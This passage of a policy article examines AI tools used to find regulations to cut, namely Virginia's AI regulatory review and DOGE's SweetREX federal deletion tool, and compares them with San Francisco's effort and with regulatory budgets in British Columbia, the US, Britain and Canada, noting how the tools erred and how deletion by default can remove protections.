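The tool looked for wordy passages and for contradictions, both within regulations and between regulations and statutes. It also read every guidance document on the state's regulatory website and suggested shortening most of them by 10 to 50 per cent. Many agencies said they lacked the time to act on these suggestions. The cut in guidance grew only from 47.9 to 49.7 per cent after July 2025, and nearly all of it came from deleting whole documents.

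The office does not say how many rules the tool flagged or how many mistakes it made, but it does give one reason the tool sometimes flags a rule wrongly. Virginia's regulations often cite only some of the laws behind them, so the tool may have to search all state and federal law to find out whether a regulation has a legal basis.

The 35.7 per cent figure also includes requirements that still exist, because Virginia gave agencies partial credit for making a requirement less strict. For example, the board for barbers and cosmetology earned a one-third credit for reducing cosmetologists' required training from 1,500 hours to 1,000.

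The housing department had 161,262 requirements, nearly half the state's total, and considered 98.5 per cent of them critical to health, safety and welfare. It claimed a reduction of 25.7 per cent without deleting that share of its requirements. It calculated that changes to the building code saved $24,102 on a new house, then divided this by $93,870, an estimate of what regulation adds to the cost of building one. If the department applied that percentage to all its requirements, about 41,400 of the state's 119,784 reported cuts represent savings on new houses rather than deleted requirements.

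Another 57,000 or so came from outside documents, such as technical standards, that regulations had required people to follow. The agency no longer enforced many of these requirements. Deleting an unenforced requirement saves little work, although newcomers who read the regulation no longer have to find out that it isn't enforced.

The office estimates that Virginians save $1.4 billion a year, and a builder who saves $24,102 on a house benefits however the state counted the saving. But much of that saving is in substantive costs, and the percentage is a poor measure of how much paperwork was cut.

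The AI review lasted less than a year. Youngkin's successor, Abigail Spanberger, rescinded his orders and all guidance on the AI pilot, effective 1 July 2026, in *Executive Order 17 (2026) Development and Review of State Agency Regulations*. Agencies still have to review their regulations every four years and look for overlaps and conflicts. They may presumably use AI for this, but no longer have to. Repealed requirements stay repealed unless an agency adopts them again.

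### The federal deletion tool

In *DOGE's AI tool misreads law*, Thubron describes a much larger plan by the US government. The Washington Post reported in July 2025 that the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), President Trump's cost-cutting team, wanted to run about 200,000 federal regulations through an AI tool and eliminate half of them by January 2026.

According to *SweetREX Deregulation AI Decision Tool* (2026), the instructions for staff at the federal housing department, a language model received each section of a regulation, the statutes that authorized it and nine grounds for deletion. The grounds included going beyond the best reading of the statute and merely repeating the statute. Staff then agreed or disagreed with each of the model's recommendations in a spreadsheet with one row per section. After that, the software was supposed to draft the repeal, sort the public's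 comments and draft the final rule.

DOGE told staff that its AI tool for cutting regulations would save 93 per cent of their time. In FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD*, a former Labor Department official called DOGE's assumptions about reviewing comments "wildly incorrect" because the review often took weeks, even for rushed rules.

The procedure favoured deletion. Staff had to write three or four sentences of reasons to keep a section that the tool had marked for deletion, about one sentence to delete a section that it would have kept, and nothing to accept a deletion. An official who wanted to keep 300 marked sections would have had to write at least 900 sentences.

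The model also lacked information it needed. Three of the nine grounds concerned economic harm, such as undue burdens on small businesses, but DOGE's list of what the model received contains only statutes. To judge whether a rule's costs exceeded its benefits, the model would have had to rely on what it had learned in training.

The housing department used the tool to make decisions on 1,083 sections, and the consumer finance bureau used it to write all its deregulations, according to DOGE slides reported by the Post and quoted in Geek News Central (2025). A housing employee told the Post that the tool had sometimes misread the law and wrongly concluded that a regulation went beyond its statute (quoted in Lambert, *DOGE Builds AI Tool to Cut 50 Percent of Federal Regulations*).

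It is unclear whether the housing department repealed anything as a result. A person familiar with the documents told FedScoop that they do not show whether it did, and the department's list of its AI uses does not include the tool. A contributor to Notice & Comment wrote that the expected surge of federal proposals had "yet to materialize".

In July 2026 the administration published a plan that targets 702 rules, with projected savings of $1.5 trillion, as Revell (2026) reports in *Trump admin maps out sweeping rollback of regulations*. That is less than 1 per cent of the 100,000 deletions DOGE wanted, although a single rule can contain many sections. The tool still exists in some form, as the White House budget office has introduced a "SweetREX Regulation AI Plan Builder", according to Democracy Forward, a legal group that obtained the records.

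Drafting repeals faster with AI may not remove rules faster if judges reject the repeals, former officials warn in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*. When an agency loses in court, the rule stays in place despite the staff time spent on the repeal.

| | San Francisco | Virginia | Federal tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| What AI examined | 16 million words of city law | State regulations and guidance | 1,083 sections at the housing department |
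| Proposed for removal | 174 reports to delete or merge | No total published | 100,000 regulations planned |
| Removed | Most of the proposal, after amendments | At most 9 percentage points of the cut | No confirmed repeals at the housing department |
| Known errors | No rate published | False alarms from missing citations | Misread statutes |
| Late 2026 | Ordinance passed in July | Order rescinded in July | Budget office has its own version |

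San Francisco made the most progress, and its search was the narrowest. The city used its tool only for the factual question of whether a passage requires a report, and people decided whether the report was worth having. DOGE used its model for both kinds of judgement.

### Budgets and trades

Governments cut rules before they had AI. In 2001 a new government in British Columbia told ministries to count every step that their rules required of people and firms. It set a target of removing a third of these requirements within three years, and ministries had to remove two for each one they added. After the province met its target, ministries had to remove only one for each one they added, so that the total would not grow again. This is the regulatory budget behind the 36 per cent cut that Coffey and McLaughlin reported.

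The province's success suggests that a firm limit and a public count matter more than search technology. Chaudhri and colleagues, who include McLaughlin, report that economic growth rose after the reform. But the same government cut income taxes by about a quarter in 2001, which makes the effect of the regulatory budget harder to isolate. A one-minute form and a month-long inspection also each count as one requirement, so the count doesn't measure how much work people saved.

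In 2017 Trump ordered US agencies to repeal two rules for each one they added, and later claimed a ratio of 22 to 1 for the first year. Cary Coglianese, Natasha Sarin and Stuart Shapiro concluded in 2020 that such claims were greatly exaggerated. Among other problems, the administration had counted deregulatory actions of every size but only the most significant new rules.

Trump's second administration requires ten deregulatory changes for each new rule (Klawans, 2026, *The 7 biggest deregulation actions Trump has taken*). The American Action Forum's figures show that agencies completed about five deregulatory rules for each regulatory one in 2026, yet paperwork still grew. The figures don't show how much more it would have grown without the requirement.

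AI could make such trades easier to game, because it is good at finding rules that nobody follows. If San Francisco had a ten-for-one rule, cutting its 174 reports could have allowed 17 new requirements, or 87 under a two-for-one rule. The furniture maker would not benefit when the report on newspaper racks disappeared, but it might have to comply with all the new requirements. DOGE told agencies that its tool would help them "easily meet the 10:1 cut ratio". Agencies would eventually run out of rules that nobody follows, and would then have to give up something they still used.

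A government can avoid this by offsetting the cost of new rules rather than their number. In 2011, Britain began requiring departments to offset the estimated cost to business of each new regulation. But its National Audit Office pointed out in 2016 that the government had later excluded some of its most expensive decisions from the calculation, including a large rise in the minimum wage. Since 2012, Canada has required regulators to offset the administrative cost of a new rule as well as repeal an old one. That comes closer to limiting paperwork, provided that regulators estimate the costs honestly.

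### Protections with unwritten reasons

A rule's text often doesn't explain why the rule exists. Suppose the fire department requires workshops to lock up their varnish because a child once got into a store and started a fire. A model given only the rule and a fire safety statute may flag the rule as exceeding the statute's requirements.

Part of this problem is easy to fix. US agencies have to explain a rule when they adopt it, and a model can read that explanation along with the rule, although DOGE's list of inputs didn't include these explanations. Other reasons are never written down. For example, environmental groups may have accepted a looser solvent limit in return for a yearly report, so deleting the reporting requirement would break the bargain. DOGE's instructions partly allowed for this by letting staff exclude sections that had come out of formal negotiations.

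A report that nobody reads may also be useful. A police department that has to publish how it uses surveillance cameras must at least keep track of that use, and its officers know that someone could ask about it.

People can catch such cases if they know what the rule is for. In San Francisco the city attorney's staff checked the tool's findings by hand and consulted departments, yet the draft still listed the domestic violence data for removal. The consultation may have relied too heavily on the departments that write the reports, which know what a report costs to produce but not always who uses it. The delay gave others time to object. A review of 100,000 federal regulations in a few months would have left little time for that. If all 100,000 had been deleted and 2 per cent of the deletions had been mistakes, the country would have lost 2,000 useful rules.

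People working without AI also remove protections. Virginia's housing officials relaxed limits on the height of stairs because they thought the old ones added cost without much safety, and they may or may not have been right. Keeping every rule in case it has a hidden purpose also causes problems. For example, San Francisco's staff were technically breaking the law whenever they failed to write a report about racks that no longer existed.

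The objection therefore applies more to deletion by default than to the use of AI. A model can list candidates for deletion, but anyone who wants to delete a rule should have to find out why it exists, and the people who rely on it need time to respond. Smaller bills would help, as one San Francisco supervisor argued. A city could also suspend a doubtful reporting requirement for a year and see who asks for the report, though this would be a poor way to test a safety rule, such as one about locking up varnish.
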